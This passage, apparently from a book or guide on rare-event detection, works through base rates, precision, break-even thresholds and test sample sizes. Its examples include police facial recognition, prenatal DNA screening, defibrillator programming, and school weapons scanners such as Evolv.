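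An average can hide differences between groups. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of those ten people were black. Ten cases are too few for a good estimate, but even if half of all the faces scanned had belonged to black people, there would be only about a 5% chance of eight or more of the ten being black. A force should count false alerts by group over several years and also record how many people from each group walk past the cameras, since it needs both numbers to calculate each group's rate.

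### What a longer watchlist does

The software compares each face with every photograph on the watchlist. If each comparison has a small probability q of producing a false match, a list of N photographs gives a false-positive rate of about N × q per face. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses this rule to scale its results from a test with 180,000 photographs. The estimated rate is about 1 in 5,700 faces for a list of 18,000 and about 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The sensitivity was 89% in both cases.

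A longer list also gives the system more people to find. If the added people are as likely to walk past as those already on the list, true and false alerts grow in proportion, and precision stays about the same. Precision falls if the added people are unlikely to be in the area. Suppose a list of 1,800 local suspects yields 20 true alerts and about 1.75 false ones per 100,000 faces, a precision of 92%. Adding 16,200 suspects who live in distant cities could leave the true alerts at 20 and raise the false ones to 17.5, lowering precision to 53%.

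In December 2025 Manchester's city-centre watchlist grew from about 2,800 photographs to about 9,200, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). There was one alert per 4,700 faces in two deployments shortly before the change and one per 2,400 in three deployments after it, and the register lists none of the alerts as false. The alert rate about doubled while the watchlist more than tripled. This may be because the people added were less likely to pass by, but five deployments are too few to establish that.

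Laboratory rates may also be a poor guide to performance on the street. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory's earlier test of software from the Japanese company NEC found a false-positive rate of 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6. Scaled up to the roughly 18,000 photographs on London's list, that rate would mean about 1,400 false alerts in 2026, but the police recorded 17. London's higher threshold of 0.64 probably explains part of the gap, because small changes in this range can matter a great deal. In the Corsight test, which used a scale up to 100, raising the threshold from 55 to 61 eliminated the few remaining false alerts, even with 180,000 photographs. Differences in the software version, the crowds and the way the police count faces may also contribute.

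### Prenatal screening for rare deletions

The same arithmetic applies to prenatal blood tests, which analyse fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood. Laboratories first used them to look for an extra chromosome, as in Down syndrome, and later for microdeletions, which are small missing pieces of a chromosome. Most microdeletions are very rare. One of the more common, the 22q11.2 deletion, can cause heart defects, immune problems and learning difficulties.

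Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, compared the screening results of 18,289 pregnancies with genetic tests of the fetus or baby. Twelve had the deletion. The original algorithm flagged 38 pregnancies, 9 of them affected, for a precision of 24%. An updated algorithm found 10 of the 12 and raised only 9 false alarms, for a precision of 53%. With only 12 affected pregnancies, the sensitivity estimates are rough. But precision improved almost entirely because false alarms fell from 29 to 9, as expected from the formula. At the same error rates, the updated algorithm's precision would be only about 10% for a deletion ten times as rare.

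In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that these tests may give false results and that patients should not rely on them alone for a diagnosis. It knew of people who had ended pregnancies based on a screening result, without a confirmatory test. Doctors can confirm a result by testing cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus. Taking the cells carries a small risk of miscarriage, which is one reason to screen first and offer the procedure mainly to those with a positive result.

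A test with 24% precision can still be useful. A positive result raises the probability of the deletion from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 4, which is enough for many patients to want the diagnostic procedure. But a probability of 1 in 4 is far too low to justify ending a pregnancy because of the deletion. The precision a system needs therefore depends on what action follows the alarm.

### Putting bounds on an unknown base rate

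All these calculations need a base rate, and for rare events nobody knows it well. Often a designer can work backwards instead. Rearranging the odds formula gives the base rate at which alarms would reach a required precision:

required prior odds = required odds of a correct alarm × f / s

For half of the school camera's alarms to be correct, the prior odds would have to be 1 to 90,000, or about two visible guns a day. No ordinary school has anywhere near that many, so the designer can rule out 50% precision without knowing whether a gun appears there every 50 days or every 500.

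Even if the event has never happened, the record gives an upper bound on its rate. When guns appear independently at an average rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in n days is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. After 100 days without a gun, the 95% upper bound is therefore 3 guns per 100 days. With 200,000 sightings a day, that is 1 gun in 6.7 million sightings, so the precision is at most about 1.3%. The record gives no lower bound above zero, and the upper bound holds only if someone would have noticed a gun that the camera missed.

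Pooling records from similar places lowers the upper bound. If 100 schools each went 100 days without a gun, the bound would fall to 3 in 10,000 school days. But that bound applies to the average school in the group, and a school with a recent history of violence may be well above the average.

Alarms that someone has checked can also help estimate how common the target is. In Western Australia, 283 correct alerts mean that at least 1 face in 4,900 belonged to someone on the watchlist. If the software detected 89% of such people, as the Corsight software did in the laboratory, the true figure would be about 1 in 4,300. If it detected only half, the figure would be about 1 in 2,400. Unchecked alarms are much less useful for estimating how common a rare event is. The school camera would produce about 2 alarms a day with or without guns, and a 1% error in the estimated false-positive rate would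 change the expected number of alarms by more than real guns would.

The base rate can also change from one place or day to the next. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras produced one alert per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 at the other deployments. An air-defence battery may have only friendly aircraft overhead for hours, then come under missile attack within minutes. A designer should calculate precision separately for the quietest conditions in which the system will be allowed to act, when the largest share of its alarms will be false.

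## Setting the threshold

In the school-camera example, 0.89% of alarms are correct. Whether that is enough to justify sending armed police depends on the losses from a false alarm and from a miss, which are given in the table.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, L_FP the loss from a false alarm and L_FN the loss from a miss. Acting is wrong only if the case is negative, so it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_FP. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L_FN. Acting is better if

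p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same cut-off for decisions such as fraud detection and medical diagnosis. For the school camera, the cut-off is 1/101, or 0.99%. The probability of a real threat after an alarm is only 0.89%, so an alarm alone does not justify an armed response.

Adding up the losses over 50 school days also shows that responding to every alarm is worse than responding to none. If officers respond to every alarm, they make about 100 false responses, for a loss of 100, and the detector still misses a tenth of the guns, which adds an average loss of 10, for a total of 110. If they respond to none, the one gun goes unanswered, for a loss of 100.

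The rule can also be written with the base rate, b, on one side and the evidence on the other. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears in positive cases than in negative ones, which for an alarm is s / f, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, acting is better if

likelihood ratio > (L_FP / L_FN) × (1 − b) / b

For the school, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 9,999,999, or about 100,000, and the alarm's likelihood ratio is 90,000. This form separates the likelihood ratio, which engineers can raise, from the facts about the school and the judgement about losses on the right.

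The alarm falls short by only a tenth, so small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Probability that an alarm is correct | Cut-off | Send armed officers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 0.99% | No |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 0.99% | 0.99% | Tie |
| False-positive rate of 0.8 in 100,000 | 1.11% | 0.99% | Yes |
| One gun per 40 school days | 1.11% | 0.99% | Yes |
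| Loss of 120 for an unanswered gun | 0.89% | 0.83% | Yes |

No school knows its base rate to within 20%, and few boards could say whether a missed gun is 100 or 120 times as bad as a false armed response. With estimates this imprecise, a designer can conclude only that the two options are about equally bad. The designer should look for a third option, such as a quick check before the response, instead of refining the estimates.

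### Average alarms and borderline alarms

The 0.89% is an average over all alarms, but some alarms have much higher scores than others. Suppose that 25 of the 100 false alarms and two-thirds of the true ones have a high score. Over 50 days, the high-scoring group then contains 25 false alarms and an average of 0.6 true ones, so 2.3% of its alarms are correct. In the low-scoring group, only 0.4% are. Officers should respond only to the high-scoring group. The expected loss is then 25 for false responses plus 40 for unanswered guns, and this total of 65 is lower than the loss from responding to every alarm or to none.

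The average can also make a threshold look acceptable when it is too low. If guns were twice as common, 1.8% of all alarms would be correct, well above the 0.99% cut-off. But only 0.8% of the low-scoring alarms would be correct, so responding to them would still do more harm than good. The threshold should be the score at which a case has a 0.99% probability of being a gun, because a lower threshold would add too many false alarms for each extra gun detected. On the ROC curve, this is the point where the slope equals the right-hand side of the likelihood-ratio rule, here 100,000.

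### Why the score must be a probability

The break-even rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it works only if the score is a probability. Suppose 1 in 10 of the detector's training images showed a gun, and nobody has corrected the scores for the school's base rate. An engineer who set the threshold to 0.0099 would get alarms for sightings with a chance of being a gun as low as about 1 in 111 million. The correct threshold for the uncorrected scores is about 0.99991. Singh and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds also become unreliable when a classifier is overconfident, a problem that correcting for the base rate does not fix.

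Calibration matters most near the cut-off. If a sighting's true probability is 30%, the software can report 20% or 60% without changing the decision, as long as all three figures are on the same side of the cut-off.

A designer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can still use them to rank cases. The designer can run the detector on labelled recordings, count the misses and false alarms at each threshold, weight them by the real base rate and the loss each causes, and choose the threshold with the lowest total loss. This takes a lot of data when false alarms are rare. At the school camera's false-positive rate, a million ordinary sightings would produce only about ten false alarms.

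### Capping the false-positive rate

A designer can set the threshold using a fixed limit on false alarms instead of a loss ratio. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that acting on the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most positive cases within such a limit. The break-even rule ranks cases the same way, so the two approaches differ only in where they set the threshold.

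A school district that allows one false armed response per school a year, with 200,000 sightings per school on each of 180 school days, needs a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 36 million sightings. It can calculate this limit without knowing how often guns appear or estimating the harm from a missed one. This is useful when the base rate is little more than a guess.

The drawback of a cap is that it does not respond to circumstances. If the police receive a credible threat that makes a gun ten times as likely, the break-even rule lowers the required likelihood ratio from 100,000 to 10,000, and the ordinary alarm becomes enough. Under a fixed cap, the threshold does not change. When the school is nearly empty and guns are even rarer than usual, the break-even rule raises the threshold, while the cap still permits the same rate of false alarms per sighting.

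This flexibility helps only if the estimate behind it is accurate. If the threat was a hoax, the lower threshold would expose students to more false armed responses for no benefit. A designer can follow the break-even rule but never lower the threshold below what the cap allows. If the cap is much stricter than the break-even rule, the people who set it probably care about a harm that the loss table omits or undervalues, and they should identify that harm.

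### A randomised trial of higher thresholds

Threshold changes are seldom tested in randomised trials, but they have been for implanted defibrillators. The MADIT-RIT trial, which Boston Scientific funded, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All had received the device for primary prevention, meaning that they were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but no such rhythm had prompted the implant. The table combines the settings with results from two American College of Cardiology summaries, *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* and *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)*.

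| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats a minute | After 2.5 seconds | None | After 60 seconds |
| Treatment at 200–249 | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds |
| Treatment at 250 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Patients with appropriate treatment | 27% | 13% | 8% |
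| Hazard ratio, first inappropriate treatment | – | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Hazard ratio, death | – | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |
| Hazard ratio, first fainting episode | – | 1.32 (0.71 to 2.47) | 1.09 (0.58 to 2.05) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.21 means that, at any given time, patients with the high-rate setting were about a fifth as likely as those with the conventional one to have their first inappropriate treatment. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The high-rate setting mainly raises the heart-rate threshold. The delayed setting requires the rhythm to last longer, which is also a form of confirmation.

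The evidence that higher thresholds prevent needless treatment is strong. Needless treatment was the trial's primary outcome, the effect was large, and an independent panel judged whether each treatment had been appropriate. Most of the reduction was in rapid pacing. Inappropriate pacing fell from 104 cases with the conventional setting to 20 and 25 with the other two, and inappropriate shocks fell from 31 to 14 and 15.

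The evidence on deaths is weaker. Death was a secondary outcome, and only 71 patients died, so a few more or fewer deaths in one group would have changed the result noticeably. The interval for the high-rate setting ranges from a large benefit to a modest one, and the interval for the delayed setting barely includes no effect.

It is also unclear why fewer patients would have died. One explanation is that needless treatment injures the heart. The review by the American College of Cardiology cites evidence that shocks can weaken the heart muscle, and suggests that inappropriate pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought, because pacing fell so much more than shocks. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients in the trial who had received inappropriate treatment were 2.6 times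 as likely to die. But those who had received appropriate shocks were 6.3 times as likely to die, even though shocks that stop a deadly rhythm presumably save lives on balance. A more natural explanation is that sicker patients have more dangerous rhythms and also die sooner. Differences in how sick patients were could also explain some of the link between inappropriate treatment and death.

Another of their results counts against the idea that needless treatment caused most of the extra deaths. Without adjustment, patients with the conventional setting were about 2.2 times as likely to die as those with the high-rate setting (the inverse of 0.45). After Ruwald and colleagues adjusted for the treatments each patient received, the ratio was still 2.0. If the treatments had caused most of the difference, the adjustment should have removed most of it. Chance may account for part of the difference,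 or the treatments may do harm in a way the adjustment did not capture.

The fall in appropriate treatment may be the most useful result for setting a threshold. The share of patients who received any appropriate treatment, meaning a true positive, fell from 27% to 13% and 8% with the new settings. These settings look much worse on sensitivity alone, but deaths did not rise, and the number of appropriate shocks did not differ significantly between the groups. Many of the avoided treatments were probably for rhythms that would have stopped without help. Missing such a rhythm does little harm, so a designer who assigned it the same loss as missing ventricular fibrillation would have set the threshold too low. The trial could not rule out harm from the new settings, because the interval for fainting with the high-rate setting extends to more than twice the conventional rate.

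The review by the American College of Cardiology advised doctors to consider treating only rhythms of 200 beats a minute or more in primary-prevention patients. In 2015 heart-rhythm societies from North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America jointly recommended setting the slowest treated rate for these patients between 185 and 200, and having the device wait at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treating. A patient who has already had a dangerous rhythm at 180 beats a minute needs a lower threshold, because a rhythm at that rate is much more likely to be dangerous in that patient.

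### Minimum standards for external defibrillators

Automated external defibrillators are the portable machines found in airports and offices. Bystanders attach them to people who have collapsed and are not breathing normally, so a large share of the cases need a shock. If the heart is in ventricular fibrillation, the chance of survival falls with every minute without a shock.

The manufacturer of an automated external defibrillator sets its threshold in advance, and standards limit both missed shocks and unnecessary ones. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that the device correctly identify more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation of clear amplitude (its sensitivity). It also recommended that the device correctly withhold a shock in more than 99% of cases of normal rhythm and more than 95% of cases of other rhythms that need no shock, including a flat line (its specificity).

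A false-positive rate of 5% would be far too high for the school camera, which would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. The same rate can be acceptable for a defibrillator used on collapsed patients. If a quarter of those patients have a shockable rhythm and the machine has a sensitivity of 90%, then 86% of its decisions to shock are correct.

The break-even rule also applies when the machine advises no shock. In the same example, 3.4% of patients who get that advice do have a shockable rhythm. If missing one were ten times as bad as a needless shock, the cut-off would be 9%, and withholding the shock would be right. If it were 50 times as bad, the cut-off would be 2%, and a shock would be right even when the machine advised against it. A designer who accepted that ratio would need a more sensitive algorithm. The machine also analyses the rhythm again after a couple of minutes of chest compressions,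 so a miss often delays the shock rather than preventing it.

### The British police database

Police in the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs for an unknown suspect's face. The software returns a list of candidates whose similarity scores exceed a face-match threshold. Unlike live face recognition, the search happens after the event, typically with an image from a security camera or phone.

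In September 2024, police leaders learned from National Physical Laboratory tests that the system produced more false candidates for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey took these events and figures from the council's documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

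The National Physical Laboratory later published detailed results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers searched a test database of about 180,000 images 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who were not. The false-candidate columns give the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | True match returned | False candidate, all | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
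|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that, at the setting the police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. More recent search results also suggest that the police have not gone back to the stricter setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate, reports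 that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match.

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned candidates from 56% to 14%, a fall that appears in neither the laboratory's report nor the Home Office summary. That fall alone cannot show whether the forces were right to object, because the published extracts do not show how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false candidates and fewer than 2% of the true ones. The police would have lost a larger share of true matches, because the laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and true matches score lower when the image is blurred or taken from above.

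The size of the database, however, favors a higher threshold. A larger database produces more false matches, as a longer watchlist does, and the real database is about 100 times the size of the test one. If errors were independent, the false-candidate rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. The council could have measured the trade-off directly by following up a sample of the lost candidates and counting how many were correct.

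A low threshold is easier to defend if a false candidate does little harm. The Home Office maintains that the harm is small because a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine each match and look for other evidence. But the harm depends on whether officers make those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectorate found some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a result. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Alvi Choudhury has since brought a claim over one.

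### One threshold, several error rates

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false candidate in 9.9% of searches for black women and 0.1% of searches for white women. The test included only 60 black women, so the true rate for black women could plausibly be 5% or 15%, but chance cannot explain a gap this wide. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of a match for a black woman than for a white woman. Because the scores are not calibrated within each group, a single score threshold corresponds to different thresholds on the match probability that the break-even rule uses.

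Most of the people harmed are false candidates, people in the database whom the system wrongly lists as possible matches and the police may then investigate. They are usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the image. Who is listed also depends on whose images the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, black women made up 37% of the top false candidates in the laboratory's calculations, and white men 4%. When the researchers weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares were 9% and 29%. A force that counted only the people on its lists could therefore overlook the bias.

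Raising the threshold reduces the difference between groups in false candidates but creates one in misses. At 0.90, the software returned no false candidates in the test, but it found 99% of the Asian men it should have found and only 83% of the black men. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise false candidates or misses, but generally not both, and the police would have to classify people by race before each search.

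A better classifier can ease the conflict. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database uses a version from 2020, which the maker has since updated several times. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of NEC's software found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6. In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement that also has settings without significant differences, though someone still has to choose one of them.

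In the British case, the organisations that wanted the leads chose the threshold. The people whose photographs are in the database, some of whom were never convicted, had no say. The data protection regulator did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police leaders did, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government plans a law that would create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). That body could require the police to publish the threshold, the error rates for each group at that threshold, and the loss ratio that justifies it.

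## Testing the error rates before and during use

The break-even rule requires measured values for sensitivity and the false-positive rate. A buyer who sees these figures in a brochure should ask how many cases they come from and what kind. For rare events, there are often too few cases to support the figures.

### How many cases a claim needs

If a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the school camera's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent sightings of people without guns, with no false alarms.

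A detector that only just meets the claim will nearly always fail this test. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises an average of three false alarms in 300,000 sightings and has only a 5% chance of raising none. Even a detector with a tenth of that false alarm rate fails about one time in four. A larger test can allow some false alarms. The upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n after one false alarm in n sightings and 6.3/n after two, so allowing two requires about 630,000 sightings. The tester has to fix the number of sightings in advance, because someone who keeps adding sightings until the result looks good will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time.

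The school produces 200,000 sightings a day, which gives the tester plenty of negatives but very few guns. If a detector catches 29 guns out of 29, the tester can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 90%, because a less sensitive detector would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. At one gun per 50 school days, collecting 29 guns takes 1,450 school days, or about eight school years. If the detector misses one gun, the tester needs 46 guns for the same confidence, which takes almost 13 years.

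### Why a frame is not a trial

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent trials, and video contains far fewer of those than frames. A student who stands under a camera for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second, with the same coat, bag and lighting. If the detector gets one of those frames right, it will probably get most of them right. Separate sightings are also correlated, because the same students walk past the same cameras every day.

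Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If n cases come in groups of m, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 300,000 sightings come from 3,000 people, each seen 100 times, and ρ is 0.2. The sightings then equal about 14,400 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,800. At that rate the school would have 42 false alarms a day. A test without errors gives no estimate of ρ, so the tester has to take ρ from earlier tests or, more cautiously, count people and scenes instead of frames.

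Developers also need to keep each scene entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If they split the frames of one recording between the two, the detector will have trained on near-copies of the test frames.

### What staged tests can replace

Actors who carry guns or replicas past the cameras can produce 29 positives in a morning. This can show whether a camera resolves a handgun across a car park and how long an alert takes to reach the right person. But 29 passes by one actor with one pistol count as little more than one independent trial. Even a varied set of actors, weapons and clothes reflects the tester's ideas about how people carry guns. A staged test also leaves out most of the umbrellas, instruments and theatre props that cause false alarms on an ordinary day, and it cannot measure the base rate.

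The measured error rate also depends on the mix of objects in the test. Suppose a walk-through scanner finds every gun but only 60% of knives. Its sensitivity to "weapons" is 96% in a test with nine guns for every knife and 80% in a test with equal numbers. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate figure for each kind of weapon.

### Single answers and consistent answers

A detector can have a high average accuracy and still fail on small variations of a scene it usually gets right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 general-purpose AI models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The 544 questions were ones most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants, and more than half were about an image. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of answering all four variants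 correctly four times each (16 correct answers) averaged 85.8%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time, so running it again on the same image would rarely have helped. If its errors had been random, it would have gotten all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions. The weaker models' errors varied more from one try to the next.

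About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failed cases. Another AI model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. More reasoning did little to improve results on visual tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks and by 3 on visual ones. A gun detector built on such a model would have to judge whether an object is in a person's hand or on a table behind them, often when the object is half hidden.

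These percentages are not error rates for a camera, because the researchers chose questions that had made at least one model fail, and most of the image questions used AI-generated pictures. The benchmark is far too small to test a rate of 1 in 100,000. Even for a model with a perfect score, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.6%, or about 2% if each family counts as one trial.

The method is still useful for a camera. A tester can film each staged scene several times with small changes, such as the gun in the other hand or the actor a step to the left, and report both the share of clips the detector gets right and the share of scenes in which it gets every clip right. Consistency matters most for false alarms, because one correct alarm is enough to detect a person with a gun who passes several cameras, but a person with an umbrella is safe from a false alarm only if the detector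 is right at every camera.

### When conditions change

A classifier's measured error rates apply only to conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. Light and weather change over the day and the year. A new camera may compress its images more, an old one may have a dirty lens, and a software update may alter the contrast.

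Suppose the school camera's false-positive rate is 1 in 200,000 in daylight and 1 in 20,000 at dusk. In a test with 5% of sightings at dusk, the average rate is about 1 in 138,000, below the claimed 1 in 100,000. In December, with 30% of sightings at dusk, it is about 1 in 54,000, and the school gets 3.7 false alarms a day instead of 1.45. A tester who has measured each condition separately can predict the December rate from the share of sightings at dusk. But each condition needs its own sample, so confirming the claim in five conditions takes about 1.5 million sightings.

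The same applies to groups of people. Even if the software for the British police database had made no errors for the 60 black women in its laboratory test, the upper bound on its error rate for black women would have been about 5%.

Reweighting cannot help with conditions that nobody tested. *Point, click, destroy* reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding military targets in images. It reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. A classifier's scores may not reveal such a shift, because a network can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data.

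A trial at the site can reveal the problem before anyone relies on the system. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a CurvePoint detector that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), it often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the result was nowhere near that. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The school switched the detector off and kept its existing scanners.

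The 95% target was itself poor. If it meant classifying 95% of students correctly, the system could have met it while raising 100 false alarms every morning at a school with 2,000 students and no guns.

### Why field records mislead

Once a system is in use, its operators usually learn the truth only about the cases it flagged. Suppose ten guns pass a school district's cameras, the detector flags six, and staff find all six. Nobody searches the students it did not flag, so the district records six guns and six detections, a sensitivity of 100%. If a tip-off then leads staff to one of the guns the detector missed, the recorded sensitivity falls to 86%, but the true sensitivity is 60%.

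A record without any guns is even harder to interpret. Prince William County, Virginia, reported no firearms in its schools in 2023–24, and a school board member cited the district's security data as evidence that its Evolv walk-through weapons scanners were a good investment, according to WTOP's *Prince William schools officials* (2024). The scanners may have deterred students from bringing guns, they may have missed some, or they may have made no difference because no student would have brought one anyway.

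An irreversible action can also destroy the evidence needed to judge the classifier's decision. After a missile hits an aircraft, investigators may struggle to tell whether the track looked hostile. After a defibrillator shock ends a rhythm, nobody can find out whether the rhythm would have stopped on its own. The system should therefore save the raw sensor data, the score, the threshold and the software version before it acts, and store them where the operator cannot alter them.

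In war, the side that fired often decides how to record the result. The Intercept (2020) reported that, according to experts, looser US targeting standards in Somalia may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If that happened, the official number of false alarms would fall even if targeting had not improved.

### Evolv and school weapons scanners

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The scanners were then in more than 800 schools. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives, but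 acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some and would raise more false alarms.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as evidence gathered and evaluated objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession generally accepts. It sets no minimum number of weapons or passes, so buyers still have to calculate for themselves what a test of a given size shows.

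The order also let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv later reported that five of the 65 affected districts asked to cancel (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). The small number of requests is weak evidence that the scanners work, because a district may keep a scanner it has already paid for, or that reassures parents, without knowing how many weapons it misses.

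No federal agency tracks how schools use AI weapons detection, so the field data come from districts, local news and the company Evolv. CBS News has figures for Upper Darby in Pennsylvania, the television station WDRB has them for Jefferson County in Kentucky, and Evolv has them for Byrnes High School in South Carolina.

| District or school | Entrants who set off an alert | Weapons on record |
|---|---|---|
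| Upper Darby, from December 2024 | About 9% (70,000 of almost 800,000) | No guns found on anyone |
| Prince William County, 2024 | 8% | No firearms reported in 2023–24 |
| Byrnes High School, 2026 | 9.3% | – |
| Jefferson County, first two months of 2025–26 | – | Nearly 60 incidents, five of them detected by Evolv scanners |

The false alarm rate is fairly well known, at close to 1 in 11 in both Upper Darby and Byrnes. The vast majority of the Upper Darby alerts were for things like umbrellas and computers. If staff resolved every alert correctly, 70,000 alerts without a gun put the upper bound on precision for guns at about 1 in 23,000. Each false alarm does little harm, since staff only need to look in a bag. But if each search carried the loss of 0.02 that the school-camera example assigns to a second check, 70,000 searches would carry a total loss of 1,400, equal to the loss from 14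 unanswered guns.

Much less is known about misses. Districts and vendors often quote the "clear rate", the share of people who pass without an alert, but a scanner that never alerted would have a clear rate of 100%. The Jefferson County figures do not give the sensitivity either. A metal detector caught one more weapon and the others were found in other ways, but some of them may never have passed through a scanner. The district would need to record, for every weapon, whether it went through a scanner and whether an alert sounded.

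Even for a single gun, people can dispute whether the detector went off. In October 2026, officials in Kalamazoo, Michigan, said that a high school's detectors had not gone off when a student walked in with a firearm, while the student claimed that they had (Symonds, 2026, *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm*). If the detectors did go off, the failure lay with the staff response, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped. A log that nobody can edit would settle the question.

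Blad cites a local report that an AI detector in Nashville identified a loaded handgun in a student's backpack in March 2026. One detection is not enough to estimate how often such a detector finds guns. Maryland has commissioned a study that includes formal evaluations of school security technology, with a final report due by December 1, 2026. The Maryland Center for School Safety says the information collected for the study is not a public record, so other districts may get the conclusions without the data.

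### Project Maven in Somalia

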